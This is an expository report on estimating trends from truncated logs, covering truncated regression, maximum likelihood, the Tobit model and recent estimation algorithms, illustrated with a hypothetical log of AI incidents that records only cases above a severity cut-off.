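# Estimating a capability trend from logs that record only cases above a threshold

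## What goes missing when only cases above a cut-off are logged

In statistics, a record is truncated when it leaves out every case whose measured value falls outside some range. It contains no trace of the missing cases, not even their number. *Understanding truncation and censoring*, a tutorial from the makers of the statistics program Stata, gives the example of a fishing net. Fish smaller than the mesh swim through, and the catch doesn't show how many there were. *Truncated Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis, 2020) lists other causes of truncation, including bad data collection practices and legal or privacy constraints on data use. Truncated regression is the branch of statistics that tries to estimate a trend from the cases that remain.

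Records of AI behaviour can miss cases in the same way. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws its collection of real-world incidents from public sources, and such a log can include only what somebody noticed and thought worth recording. People still use these logs to judge whether incidents are becoming more severe, or whether AI systems manage longer tasks than they did a year ago. Those questions are about all cases, including the unrecorded ones.

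### The model

Give every case a score, y. This is the number on which someone decides whether to log the case, for instance the severity of an incident. Suppose that the scores of all cases, logged or not, scatter around a straight line in time:

y = α + βt + ε

Here t is the date, α is the mean score at the start, and the slope β is the change in the mean score per unit of time. The mean at date t is μ = α + βt. The noise ε is the difference between a case's score and the mean for its date. In the model, ε follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero, variance σ² and standard deviation σ, which is called the noise scale. About two thirds of cases lie within one σ of the mean for their date. A case enters the log if its score y is at least the cut-off c. Otherwise, the log records neither its score nor its date.

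In this example, the cut-off is 5, the noise scale is 1, and the true mean rises from 3 to 4 to 5 over three successive years, so β is 1. Exposure (the number of occasions on which a case could have arisen) is constant, and 1,000 cases occur each year.

| Year | True mean score | Cases logged, of 1,000 | Mean score in the log | Standard deviation in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 23 | 5.37 | 0.34 |
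| 1 | 4 | 159 | 5.53 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 5 | 500 | 5.80 | 0.60 |

In this example, the number of cases does not increase over the whole period, but their average severity rises by 2 points. In the log, severity rises by only 0.43 points, while the count goes up 22-fold. Anyone who took the log at face value would conclude that incidents had become far more common but hardly more severe.

### Where the logged mean comes from

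The figures in the table follow from one short calculation. Measure the noise in units of σ and call the result u, so that u follows the standard bell curve, whose height at u is φ(u). A case clears the cut-off when μ + σu ≥ c, which is to say when u ≥ z, with

z = (c − μ)/σ

Here z is the distance from the trend line up to the cut-off, measured in noise scales. In the example, z is 2, then 1, then 0. The chance that a case gets logged, or survival probability, is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. In the example, this chance is 2.3%, then 15.9%, then 50%.

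Next comes the average noise among the cases that got in. It is the average of u over the part of the curve to the right of z:

E[u | u ≥ z] = (∫ u φ(u) du, from z to ∞) / (1 − Φ(z))

The derivative of φ(u) is −uφ(u), so the integral on top is simply φ(z), and the average comes out as

λ(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

This is the inverse Mills ratio. Multiplying by σ to return to the original units and adding the mean gives the formula that Greene, in *Limited Dependent Variables*, a textbook chapter, states as a theorem:

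logged mean = μ + σλ(z)

In year 0, φ(2) is 0.054 and the survival probability is 0.0228, so λ is 2.37 and the logged mean is 3 + 2.37 = 5.37. The logged mean stays nearly flat because λ(z) is only slightly larger than z when the trend line lies well below the cut-off. Since μ + σz equals c, the logged mean μ + σλ(z) is then only a little above the cut-off, wherever the rest of the population lies.

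### How much of the slope survives

Differentiating the logged mean with respect to time shows how fast it moves. The term μ contributes β. As μ rises at the rate β, z falls at the rate β/σ, so the term σλ(z) contributes −βλ′(z). By the quotient rule λ′(z) = λ(λ − z), and therefore

slope of the logged mean = β[1 − λ(λ − z)]

The factor in square brackets always lies between 0 and 1, as Greene notes, so with a single straight trend and a fixed cut-off, the logged mean moves in the right direction but too slowly. The factor is 0.63 at z = −1, 0.36 at z = 0, 0.20 at z = 1 and 0.11 at z = 2, where the example starts. Even at z = −1, where the mean is one noise scale above the cut-off and 84% of cases enter the log, the logged slope is more than a third smaller than the true slope.

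The factor also changes as the trend line rises. In the example, the logged mean rises by 0.15 in the first interval and 0.27 in the second, so a steady trend looks like a slow one that has begun to accelerate.

The same factor multiplies the variance, so among logged cases at a given date it is σ²[1 − λ(λ − z)] instead of σ². This is why the last column of the table grows from 0.34 to 0.60 even though the true noise scale is 1 throughout. The error matters most for extreme cases. If an analyst fits an ordinary bell curve to the logged scores from year 2, with mean 5.80 and standard deviation 0.60, about 0.013% of logged cases should score 8 or more. The true share is 0.27%, about twenty times as large.

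### What a fitted line does with such a log

The usual way to fit a line is ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. On the example's 682 logged cases, it gives on average a slope of about 0.25, a quarter of the true slope, and a scatter around the line of about 0.56.

Least squares gives a biased trend because it requires the noise to be unrelated to the date. That holds across all cases but not across the logged ones, because selecting on the score also selects on the noise, as Winship and Mare (1992) explain in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*. In year 0 a case needs noise of at least +2 to be logged, while in year 2 it needs only to be above average. As the trend line rises by one point a year, the mean noise of the logged cases falls from 2.37 to 1.53 to 0.80, which cancels most of the rise. Winship and Mare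 illustrate the same bias with a sample that keeps only cases below a cut-off, people earning less than $15,000. The well-educated people in that sample have unusually low incomes for their schooling, so the effect of education looks smaller than it is.

When date is the only explanatory variable, the least-squares slope is always too shallow. This is not guaranteed in every model that adds other variables, such as the type of system or the country of deployment. Winship and Mare warn that, in general, selection can bias an estimated effect in either direction. The size of the error is also hard to guess from the log because, as Greene's chapter points out, it depends on how the explanatory variable is distributed. The quarter found here is specific to this arrangement of dates and means.

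Dropping cases by date does far less harm than dropping them by score. If a log begins only in year 1, or loses a whole year's entries in a server move, the scores in the remaining years are unaffected. A least-squares line through those years is still unbiased if their data are otherwise complete and the true trend is straight.

Collecting more cases does not help either. Stata's tutorial simulates the heights of 2,200 military recruits from a population with mean 65 and standard deviation 3.5, keeping only heights of at least 64. The mean of the remaining heights is 67.2 and their standard deviation is 2.3, almost exactly as the formulas above predict. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 67.09 to 67.28, well above 65, and a larger sample would only narrow it around the wrong value. Least squares on a truncated log is inconsistent, meaning that its estimate does not converge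 to the true value as data accumulate.

### Counts, and a cut-off that moves

The scores barely move, but the counts rise 22-fold in the example, which correctly indicates an upward trend. That rise reflects growing severity only because the example assumes constant exposure. If the mean had stayed at 3 and AI systems had been used 22 times as much, the counts would have been the same.

Lowering the cut-off can make the number of logged cases rise even when the underlying behaviour has not changed. If the true mean stays at 4, with the noise scale still 1 and 1,000 cases a year, a log with a cut-off of 6 gains 23 cases a year. If the people who keep the log then hire more staff and lower the cut-off to 5 to include milder incidents, it gains 159 cases a year, about seven times as many. The mean logged score also drops from 6.37 to 5.53, so incidents appear to have become more frequent and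 less serious.

The count also went from 23 to 159 in the first two years of the running example, when the cut-off stayed at 5 and the true mean rose from 3 to 4. In both histories, the average logged case exceeds the cut-off by 0.37 at first and by 0.53 afterwards. The whole distribution of scores, measured from the cut-off, is also the same, because it depends on μ and c only through the gap between them. Only the absolute scores show whether cases got worse or the office lowered its cut-off. If the scale drifts, so that reviewers give a 5 to cases they used to give a 6, even the absolute scores can't distinguish the two.

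The problem here is a failure of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many uses in economics, describes a quantity as identified if it would be known given unlimited data of the kind available. Here, β is identified if the distribution of logged cases determines it uniquely. Counts alone do not identify β, because a rising mean and a falling cut-off can produce identical counts however long logging continues. Lewbel adds that a quantity that is not identified has no consistent estimator.

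### Truncation and censoring

In conversation, people often use the same name for truncation and censoring, but censoring is a less severe loss. Under censoring, cases beyond the limit stay in the record and only their scores are missing. Stata's example is an instrument that cannot detect nicotine below a certain level. Every household sampled is in the data, and any reading below the detection limit is recorded as the limit itself. Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression*. Truncation hides the existence of the case, whereas censoring leaves its covariates (here, its date) available, and they call the censored problem easier.

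A censored version of the example would list all 1,000 cases each year, marking 977 of them "below 5" in year 0, 841 in year 1 and 500 in year 2. Dividing the number of remaining cases by 1,000 would give the survival probabilities of 2.3%, 15.9% and 50%. The truncated log contains only those 23, 159 and 500 cases, without the yearly totals needed to calculate the probabilities. An incident database is censored if it keeps its rejected reports with their dates, and truncated if it deletes them.

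Including the extra cases can make the estimated trend worse if their missing scores are handled carelessly. One obvious shortcut is to replace each missing score with the cut-off, 5. The yearly means are then 5.01, 5.08 and 5.40. Each is closer to the truth than the mean of the truncated log, in line with a general ranking in the textbook chapter *Censoring and Selection*, but all three are still too high. The least-squares slope through them is 0.20, even worse than before. Greene (1981) worked out the size of this error in *On the Asymptotic Bias of the Ordinary Least Squares Estimator*. When the explanatory variable is normally distributed, the fitted slope equals the true slope times the share of cases whose scores are known, which is 23% here. Three evenly spaced years are not normally distributed, so the rule is only approximate, but it comes close.

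### Working back to the whole population

A truncated record can still provide information about the cases it leaves out. Greene's chapter uses a 1987 newspaper item which reported that only 2% of American households had incomes of at least $100,000, and that the "typical" household in that group made $142,000 a year. Greene assumed that the logarithm of income is normally distributed and solved for the mean and variance that would produce these three figures. This gave an average income for all American households of $25,554, close to the official statistic of about $25,000.

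However, the newspaper supplied both the cut-off and the share of households above it, and a truncated log lacks that share. The calculation also relied on a fortunate assumption that the data followed a bell curve. If the cut-off is unknown too, it is unclear what can still be estimated. In a teaching example from UCLA, 178 students are in a programme that requires a score of at least 40. Telling the software that the requirement was 39 would slightly change the estimates, even though the lowest score in the data is 41. An analyst of AI incidents may be unsure of the cut-off by much more than one point, or doubt that there was ever a single cut-off. According to Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features*, most research on truncated regression has assumed that the logging rule is precisely known, but an unknown rule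 is the more relevant case in practice.

The remaining questions are whether an analyst can recover the slope β and the noise scale σ of all cases from the logged cases alone, and whether the analyst must know the rule that decided which cases were logged.

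## Estimating the slope and the noise variance when the cut-off is known

An analyst who knows the cut-off can estimate both β and σ from the logged cases alone, provided that the scores of all cases, logged or not, scatter normally around a straight line. The method is well established, but it takes a lot of data because cases from the far tail contain very little information about σ, and an error in σ leads to an error in β.

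### The truncated likelihood

Least squares is a special case of maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. For a normal distribution, the probability density of a score y at date t is φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ, where μ = α + βt as before. That density is wrong for a truncated log. It spreads its total probability of 1 over all scores, including those below c, which the log cannot contain. Among logged cases the whole probability lies at or above c, so the analyst has to divide the density by the survival probability:

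density of a logged score = φ((y − μ)/σ) / (σ[1 − Φ(z)]), for y ≥ c

Here z is again (c − μ)/σ. Taking logarithms and adding up over the logged cases gives the truncated log-likelihood, apart from a constant:

ℓ(α, β, σ) = Σ [−log σ − (y − μ)²/(2σ²) − log(1 − Φ(z))]

Only the last term is new. Its effect can be seen in year 0 of the running example, where the true mean was 3, the noise scale was 1 and the average logged score was 5.37. A case with exactly that score has a density of 0.024 under a bell curve centred on 3 and 0.399 under one centred on 5.37. The second density is about 17 times the first, which is why ordinary regression runs its line through the logged cases. But only 2.3% of cases fall above the cut-off when the mean is 3, compared with 64% when it is 5.37. Dividing each density by the matching share gives 1.06 for the true mean and 0.62 for the false one.

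The same thing happens in general. If data come from a density f, the average logarithm of a candidate density is largest when the candidate is f itself (Gibbs' inequality). Logged scores come from the truncated density with the true parameters, and only those parameters produce that density. Its logarithm is quadratic in y, with coefficients −1/(2σ²) on y² and μ/σ² on y, so the distribution of logged scores at any one date determines σ and μ, and two dates determine the slope β. As more cases are logged, the peak of the truncated log-likelihood therefore approaches the true parameters. With a known cut-off, β and σ are identified however high the cut-off is.

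The correction also appears in the equations for the best-fitting line. Least squares makes y − μ average zero over the logged cases. Maximizing the truncated likelihood instead makes y − μ − σλ(z) average zero, where σλ(z) is the mean noise of the logged cases. In the example, σλ(z) is 2.37, 1.53 and 0.80, and subtracting it from the yearly means of 5.37, 5.53 and 5.80 leaves 3, 4 and 5.

This likelihood uses only the distribution of scores at each date, not the number of cases, so a surge in the use of AI systems does not affect it. The cut-off can also differ from case to case, as long as the analyst knows each one. If an office lowered its cut-off from 6 to 5 on a known day, the analyst enters 6 for earlier cases and 5 for later ones, which removes the spurious fall in severity that the lower cut-off would otherwise cause.

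### From trotting horses to the New Jersey experiment

In 1897 Francis Galton examined the speeds of American trotting horses, using a register that left out horses too slow to qualify. Over the next few decades, Karl Pearson, Alice Lee and Ronald Fisher worked on estimating the mean and variance of a truncated normal distribution, without a trend. Work on the regression version goes back at least to James Tobin's 1958 paper on censored data. Takeshi Amemiya proved in 1973 that maximum likelihood is consistent for censored data, and Wise and Hausman (1977), in *Social Experimentation, Truncated Distributions, and Efficient Estimation*, proved it for truncated data, which is the harder case.

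Hausman and Wise (1976), in *The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples*, used data from an experiment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania that tested a guaranteed income for poor families. The experiment admitted only families who had earned less than one and a half times the poverty line in the previous year, a cut-off that varied with family size. They contrast this truncation with censoring, for which analysts use the Tobit model. They report that least squares had pulled the estimated effects on earnings strongly towards zero. In a related equation, ignoring the truncation often reversed the sign of the estimate. Investigators who did so often found that men with higher wages worked fewer hours, whereas Hausman and Wise estimated that a 10% higher wage went with about 1.4% more hours.

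The experiment followed its families for three years with no further limit on their income, but the later data still had the problem. Hausman and Wise estimated that permanent differences between the men made up about 86% of the variation in earnings that the other variables left unexplained, so men selected for low earnings mostly went on earning little. The keepers of an incident log would have the same problem if they tracked the systems behind logged incidents and scored everything those systems did afterwards. The new scores would have no cut-off, but the original cut-off would still have determined which systems were tracked.

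The estimator is now routine. Stata's *truncreg* command accepts either a single limit or a variable with a separate limit for each observation. Its standard errors rely on the estimates being normally distributed in large samples. *Asymptotic normality of the conditional ML estimators for the truncated regression model* (2008) examines this property.

### A change of parameters

Software finds the maximum of ℓ by searching for it. With σ unknown, this is awkward, because the log-likelihood is not concave in β and σ², even in ordinary regression, and a search that always goes uphill has no guarantee of reaching the top. Daskalakis, Stefanou and colleagues, in *Efficient Truncated Linear Regression with Unknown Noise Variance* (2021), follow a common practice and change the parameters to

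v = β/σ² and h = 1/σ²

together with g = α/σ² for the intercept. The negative log-likelihood of one logged case then becomes, apart from a constant,

L = ½hy² − (g + vt)y + log ∫ exp(−½hs² + (g + vt)s) ds, from c to ∞

where s runs over every score that could enter the log. Let y′ stand for a random logged score at date t under the trial parameters. The derivatives of L are

∂L/∂g = E[y′] − y

∂L/∂v = t(E[y′] − y)

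∂L/∂h = ½(y² − E[y′²])

So the slope of L in each direction is a difference between what the trial parameters predict for logged cases and what the log contains. Differentiating again gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It turns out to be the covariance matrix of y′, ty′ and −½y′². If one changes g, v and h in the proportions p, q and r, the curvature of L in that direction is

Var[(p + qt)y′ − ½ry′²]

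A variance cannot be negative, so L never curves downwards. Adding up over cases preserves this, so the whole negative log-likelihood is convex and has no false minimum where a search could get stuck. The same argument works for any set of loggable scores, not only those from c to infinity.

In large samples, the inverse of the curvature also gives the variances of the estimates. For the 682 logged cases of the running example, the standard error is 0.21 for the slope and 0.08 for σ. A 95% confidence interval for β would extend about 0.4 on either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to exclude the least-squares estimate of 0.25 in a typical log but wide for a sample of 682 cases. If the log had recorded all 3,000 cases, the least-squares slope would have had a standard error of 0.022. Losing the same number of cases at random would have roughly doubled that standard error, whereas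 truncation makes it about nine times as large.

### Why the noise variance is the weak point

Write e = y − c for the amount by which a logged case exceeds the cut-off. Substituting this into the bell curve shows that the density of e is proportional to

exp(−(c − μ)e/σ² − e²/(2σ²))

When the trend line is far below the cut-off, nearly all the excesses are small and the e² term has little effect. The excesses then approximately follow an exponential distribution with rate (c − μ)/σ². The log gives a good estimate of this rate, but μ and σ are hard to estimate separately because a low mean with a large spread produces almost the same excesses as a higher mean with a small spread. The two cases differ only in the slight curvature that the e² term adds.

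For a trend, the rate at date t is (c − α − βt)/σ², which falls by v = β/σ² a year. Logged cases from deep in the tail therefore show clearly whether scores are rising, but they determine the slope β only relative to σ². If the analyst sets σ² at four times its true value, the estimated slope will also be about four times its true value.

The table compares three populations that would produce the same mean score in the log when the cut-off is 5. The first is the true population in year 0. The last column gives the number of logged cases at which a false population's log-likelihood is, on average, 2 below the true population's, which corresponds to about two standard errors.

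| Mean of all cases | Noise scale | Share of cases logged | Mean score in the log | Standard deviation in the log | Logged cases needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 1 | 2.3% | 5.37 | 0.34 | – |
| −5 | 2 | 0.00003% | 5.37 | 0.36 | about 700 |
| 5.23 | 0.34 | 75% | 5.37 | 0.25 | about 15 |

We cannot use the 23 cases logged in year 0 to distinguish the true population from the one with a mean of −5, even though those 23 came from 1,000 cases and the other population would have needed about 80 million to produce as many. A few logged cases are enough to rule out a noise scale that is much too small, but hundreds may not be enough to rule out one that is much too large.

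Sometimes the fit fails altogether. For samples with a known cut-off and no trend, del Castillo (1994) proved in *The Singly Truncated Normal Distribution* that a best-fitting truncated normal distribution exists only if the standard deviation of the logged excesses is smaller than their mean. Otherwise the likelihood keeps rising as μ goes to minus infinity and σ to infinity together, and the best fit is the exponential distribution, at h = 0. The true standard deviation of a truncated normal excess is always below its mean, but the sample standard deviation can exceed the sample mean by chance. When del Castillo simulated the limiting case, in which the excesses are exponential, this happened in 25% of samples of 10 and 36% of samples of 50. More data does not help in that case, because the share approaches one half as the sample grows.

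A log that covers several years makes σ easier to estimate, because a period in which the trend line has come close to the cut-off can provide the information about σ that earlier periods lack. In the running example, year 2 provides about nine tenths of this information, and the 23 cases of year 0 provide less than one hundredth. Combining the years this way works only if σ is the same in all of them. If the spread of scores has grown, as it might when AI systems enter more varied uses, an estimate of σ taken mostly from year 2 is too large for year 0, and the estimated slope is also wrong.

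### The algorithm, step by step

Classical theory established that the estimator converges, but did not establish how its error depends on the number of explanatory variables. For known σ, Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm whose error shrinks as √(k/n), up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of explanatory variables and n is the number of logged cases. This rate holds even if the logging rule removes 99% of all cases. Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis then covered data with more explanatory variables than cases, provided only a few of the variables matter.

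These methods require what computer scientists call a membership oracle, a procedure that determines, for any score, whether a case with that score would enter the log. The rule does not have to be a single cut-off.

The 2021 algorithm of Daskalakis, Stefanou and colleagues estimates σ too. It begins by splitting the log into three equal parts. On the first part it fits an ordinary least-squares line, as if there had been no truncation. On the second it computes the mean squared distance of the scores from that line, σ₀². Both results are biased, but within limits. If every date in the log has a survival probability of at least p, then with a probability of at least 13/16 the true variance lies in the range

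σ₀² / (8[5 + 2 log(1/p)]) ≤ σ² ≤ 96σ₀²/p²

This range and an upper limit on the size of the regression coefficients define the projection set, the region in which the algorithm searches. With p = 2.3%, as in the running example, the range extends from about a hundredth of σ₀² to about 185,000 times σ₀². The projection set is meant to keep the search away from the runaway solutions that del Castillo described.

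The third part of the log serves for the search itself, by stochastic gradient descent, which improves the trial parameters a little with each case. The algorithm takes a logged score y and its date t. It then draws a random score for that date from the normal distribution with the current trial parameters and puts it to the oracle. If such a case would not enter the log, the algorithm throws the score away and draws again, until it has a simulated score y′ that passes. With a small step size η, it then makes these changes:

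g → g − η(y′ − y)

v → v − ηt(y′ − y)

h → h − ½η(y² − y′²)

If the simulated logged cases tend to score higher than the real ones, these steps lower the trial line. At the true parameters, simulated and real logged cases have the same distribution, so the steps average to zero. The algorithm never calculates a survival probability, because discarding the failed draws has the same effect as dividing by it. If a step leaves the projection set, the algorithm moves to the nearest point in the set. At the end, it converts back to β = v/h and σ² = 1/h.

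The repeated drawing, called rejection sampling, is slow when few draws pass. At the true parameters, a simulated case for year 0 takes 44 draws on average. At a mean of −5 and a noise scale of 2, it would take about 3.5 million. For the known-variance algorithm, Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues avoid this slow sampling by assuming that the loggable scores form a finite number of intervals, from which a computer can sample directly. A single cut-off meets that condition because it leaves one interval. However, the older software does just as well in that case, and the R package truncreg performed comparably in the 2021 paper's simulations. The new algorithm becomes useful when the logging rule is more complicated than one interval.

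The paper also derives confidence regions. It proves that, with suitably shrinking step sizes, the errors in the coefficients and in σ² become jointly normal as the log grows. Their covariance depends on the curvature of the likelihood at the final estimate and on how much the individual gradient steps vary, both of which the analyst can estimate from the log. The resulting region is an ellipsoid around the estimate, with a size set by a chi-squared distribution. For a truncated log, a joint region is more informative than separate intervals because the errors are correlated. In the running example, the maximum-likelihood estimates of β and σ have a correlation of about 0.6, and those of the starting mean and σ about −0.8. When the estimate of σ is too high, the estimated trend will therefore tend to start too low and rise too steeply.

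### Two bounds on the error

For a log of n cases, the 2021 paper proves two limits on the combined error in the coefficients and in σ²:

error ≤ C₁ log(n) / n^(1/4)

error ≤ C₂ / n^(1/2)

Each guarantee holds with probability at least two thirds. This probability can be raised to any level below 1 by running the algorithm enough times and keeping an estimate that is close to at least half of the others.

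The second bound falls much faster as the number of cases grows. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as many cases under the first bound and four times as many under the second. However, C₂ grows exponentially in a polynomial of 1/p, where p is again the lowest survival probability, while C₁ grows only as a polynomial in 1/p. For a heavily truncated log, C₂ may be so large that the second bound gives no useful guarantee at any realistic sample size.

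Both constants come from the flat regions described above. A proof of the n^(1/2) rate requires the likelihood to curve noticeably everywhere in the projection set. When σ is unknown, that set contains parameters under which hardly any case would reach the cut-off, and the guaranteed curvature there is exponentially small. The proof of the n^(1/4) rate requires curvature only at the true parameters, where it is much larger. In 2021, proving the faster rate with polynomial constants was an obstacle even in the simplest version of the problem, estimating the variance of a single truncated normal distribution.

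These are worst-case guarantees, and an actual estimate can be far more accurate. The standard error of 0.21 in the running example comes from large-sample theory, under which the error does shrink as 1/n^(1/2) with a moderate constant. But that theory gives no minimum log size at which it applies. Neither kind of result offers much assurance for a log with a few dozen cases in its early years.

### Why guessing the variance fails

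The problem is easier when σ is known, but the two obvious ways of getting σ from somewhere else and plugging it in fail. Daskalakis, Stefanou and colleagues show why with an example in which the scores have a mean of 0, a noise variance of 1 and no trend, and the log keeps only scores above some threshold τ.

The simplest guess for the noise variance is the variance of the logged scores. This shrinks as τ rises, and the estimated intercept ends up near τ instead of 0. With τ = 2, the logged scores have a mean of 2.37 and a variance of 0.11. If the analyst enters 0.11 as the noise variance, the estimated population mean from the truncated likelihood is 2.23. This is the bottom row of the table above, shifted down by 3. The analyst would conclude that 75% of cases exceed the threshold, when the true share is 2.3%.

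In truncated data, choosing the noise variance by matching it to the residuals favours the wrong value. This method fits a line for each variance in a grid and keeps the variance closest to that fit's mean squared residual, the average squared distance of the logged scores from the fitted line. With τ = 2 and the correct variance of 1, the fit correctly puts the mean at 0. Every logged score lies at least 2 above that, so the mean squared residual is 5.75, which differs from the assumed variance by 4.75. With the wrong variance of 0.11, the mean squared residual is 0.13, a difference of only 0.02. Collecting more data does not change the ranking.

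The check fails because logged cases are expected to lie far from the true line. The truncated likelihood allows for this. In this example, its logarithm is higher at the true parameters than at the plug-in estimate by 0.13 per logged case, so after 100 cases the likelihood is several hundred thousand times as high. The 2021 algorithm can be seen as a version of the grid search that uses the truncated likelihood instead of the residuals and gradient descent instead of a grid.

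### Whether a real log meets the assumptions

The theory assumes that someone can answer the oracle's question (would this score be logged?) for every possible score, including scores that no real case has had. A published cut-off on a fixed scale makes this possible. Editors who decide case by case usually can't answer it for every score, even if they can explain each past decision. If two editors would treat the same score differently, there is no fixed set of loggable scores, only a probability that a given score is reported. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024) calls the known set "the easier case". Both that paper and Kouridakis and colleagues take the noise variance as given in their regression models with an unknown rule, which suggests that the problem is harder when both are unknown.

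The assumption about survival is more troublesome for a trend. The 2021 paper requires the survival probability to exceed a constant p at every value of the explanatory variables that can occur in the log, which here means at every date. A rising trend breaks this requirement in its earliest years. Suppose the running example went back two more years, with true means of 1 and 2. The survival probabilities in those years would be 0.003% and 0.13%, so with 1,000 cases a year the log would most likely contain none from the earlier year and one or two from the later. If a single case from the earlier year entered the log, p would drop from 2.3% to 0.003%, and the upper end of the projection set would rise from about 185,000 times σ₀² to about 96 billion times σ₀².

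When σ is known, Daskalakis, Tzamos and colleagues need only a weaker condition. They bound an average of log(1/survival probability) over the logged cases, weighted by their explanatory variables, so a few cases from a year with a low survival probability have little effect. In the three-year example, the effective floor under this condition is about 8% instead of 2.3%.

When σ is unknown, the practical remedy is to start the analysis later. Selecting cases by date does not bias the estimates, and the early years contribute little to them. In the running example, leaving out year 0 raises the lowest survival probability from 2.3% to 15.9% and increases the standard error of the slope only from 0.21 to 0.23. However, the analyst can then no longer check whether the trend was straight from the beginning. The number of years that can be dropped is also limited, because the theory also requires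 the explanatory variables to vary enough. Truncation has already reduced that variation by concentrating the logged cases in the later years. In the example, the variance of the dates is 0.67 for all cases and 0.28 for the logged cases.

The analyst also has to supply p, since the projection set depends on it and a truncated log does not show what share of cases it has missed. One can compute a survival probability from the fitted parameters, but any error in σ carries over to it. In year 0, two populations have survival probabilities of 2.3% and 0.00003%, yet 23 logged cases are not enough to distinguish them. Even a rough count of the unlogged cases would be enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

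## What a count of the unlogged cases adds

In the running example, the log contains 23 cases from year 0. An analyst who also knows that 977 cases fell below the cut-off that year can calculate the mean and noise scale of all 1,000 by hand. If the noise is normal, a logged share of 2.3% means that z = (c − μ)/σ is 2, so the mean is two noise scales below the cut-off.

The share does not reveal how large a noise scale is. A mean of 1 with σ = 2 also puts 2.3% of cases above 5. The logged scores settle that. Their mean is μ + σλ(z), and μ equals c − σz, so

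logged mean − c = σ[λ(z) − z]

With z = 2, the bracket is 0.373. The logged mean also exceeds the cut-off by 0.373, so σ is 1 and μ is 5 − 2 = 3. In the other two years, the shares give z = 1 and z = 0, and the same steps give means of 4 and 5. The analyst solves for σ separately in each year, and so can check whether it stayed constant, an assumption the truncated analysis required.

Greene gives a similar example of a 20,000-seat arena that sells out 25% of the time and has an average attendance of 18,000. Ticket sales don't show how many people wanted to come on sold-out nights. If demand is normally distributed, these figures imply a mean demand of 18,362 and a standard deviation of 2,426.

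### The Tobit model

James Tobin's 1958 model combines shares and scores in one regression. Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods, which is zero for many households. In the model, an underlying amount follows a straight line plus normal noise, and the data show it only when it is positive. According to Amemiya's survey *Tobit Models* (1982), Tobin fitted the model to 735 households, explaining spending by the age of the household head and the ratio of liquid assets to income. The name "Tobit" combines Tobin's name with probit, the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes under normal noise.

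For an incident log, the Tobit likelihood is

L = Π Φ(z) over unlogged cases × Π φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ over logged cases

A logged case contributes the density of its score, as in ordinary regression. An unlogged case contributes the probability of falling below the cut-off at its date. Multiplying and dividing by 1 − Φ(z) for every logged case splits L into two parts:

probit part = Π Φ(z) over unlogged cases × Π [1 − Φ(z)] over logged cases

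truncated part = Π φ((y − μ)/σ) / (σ[1 − Φ(z)]) over logged cases

The second part is the truncated likelihood, so Tobit adds only the probit part. To compute it, the analyst doesn't need to score the unlogged cases but does need to know how many there were, and when they occurred, since z changes as the trend line rises. Yearly totals of 977, 841 and 500 are enough here.

The probit part alone determines only the ratio β/σ, as noted in Amemiya's survey. In the example, it gives a trend of one noise scale a year but not the size of the noise scale. The exception is when the cut-off changes by a known amount. If an office lowers its cut-off from 6 to 5 overnight, z drops by 1/σ, and the jump in the logged share identifies σ without any scores.

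Amemiya (1973), in *Regression Analysis when the Dependent Variable Is Truncated Normal*, proved that the maximum likelihood estimator of this model is strongly consistent (it converges to the true parameters with probability one) and that its errors become normal in large samples. The "truncated" in the title refers to what this report calls censoring. Consistency is easiest to see without a trend, because the equations for the best fit then use only the logged share and the first two sample moments, as Nelson (1981) notes in *A Test for Misspecification in the Censored Normal Model*. All three converge to their population values, and in the limit only the true μ and σ satisfy the equations. Randall Olsen showed that the log-likelihood is concave in β/σ and 1/σ, so a standard search finds its single peak.

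The proof assumes that the noise is normal and has the same variance for every case. According to Amemiya's survey, estimates stay consistent when successive cases are correlated, but not when the variances are unequal. Nelson calculated the error for a population in which half the cases had twice the noise scale of the other half and the mean was half a typical noise scale below the cut-off. Even with unlimited data, the estimated mean was too low by 0.16 noise scales.

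The count at least makes such errors easier to detect. Nelson's test compares the actual logged share with the share that the fitted model implies. It rejected the wrong model in 48 of 50 simulated samples of 1,000 cases, but in only 9 of 100 samples of 100 cases. Greene describes another check, which fits the probit and truncated parts of the Tobit model separately and tests whether they fit much better that way than together. The two parts can differ for substantive reasons. In an example that Greene takes from Fin and Schmidt, older buildings may catch fire more often, while newer ones may suffer larger losses because they are worth more. Tobit cannot represent that pattern because it uses one coefficient on age for both the chance of a fire and the size of the loss.

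### How much precision the count buys

The Tobit likelihood is the product of a truncated likelihood and a probit likelihood, so its information matrix (the expected curvature of the log-likelihood) is the sum of theirs. In the running example, adding the probit matrix reduces the standard error of the slope from 0.21 to 0.046 and that of σ from 0.085 to 0.031. A truncated log would need about 20 times as many cases to estimate the slope as precisely. A complete record would give a standard error of 0.022 for the slope, so the count alone removes most of the increase caused by truncation.

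A count of the unlogged cases helps most when few cases are logged. Using only the 23 cases logged in year 0, the truncated likelihood estimates the mean with a standard error of 6.0, which is too large to be useful. Adding the count of 977 unlogged cases reduces the standard error to 0.40. Both standard errors come from large-sample formulas, so with 23 logged cases they are only rough.

A count of the unlogged cases also helps when truncation is mild. Stata's simulated recruits had to have a height of at least 64, which excluded less than 40% of the population. The truncated fit to the 2,200 accepted recruits had a standard error of 0.27 for the mean height. If the recruiters had also recorded that they turned away about 1,400 men, the standard error would have been 0.065 by the same formulas.

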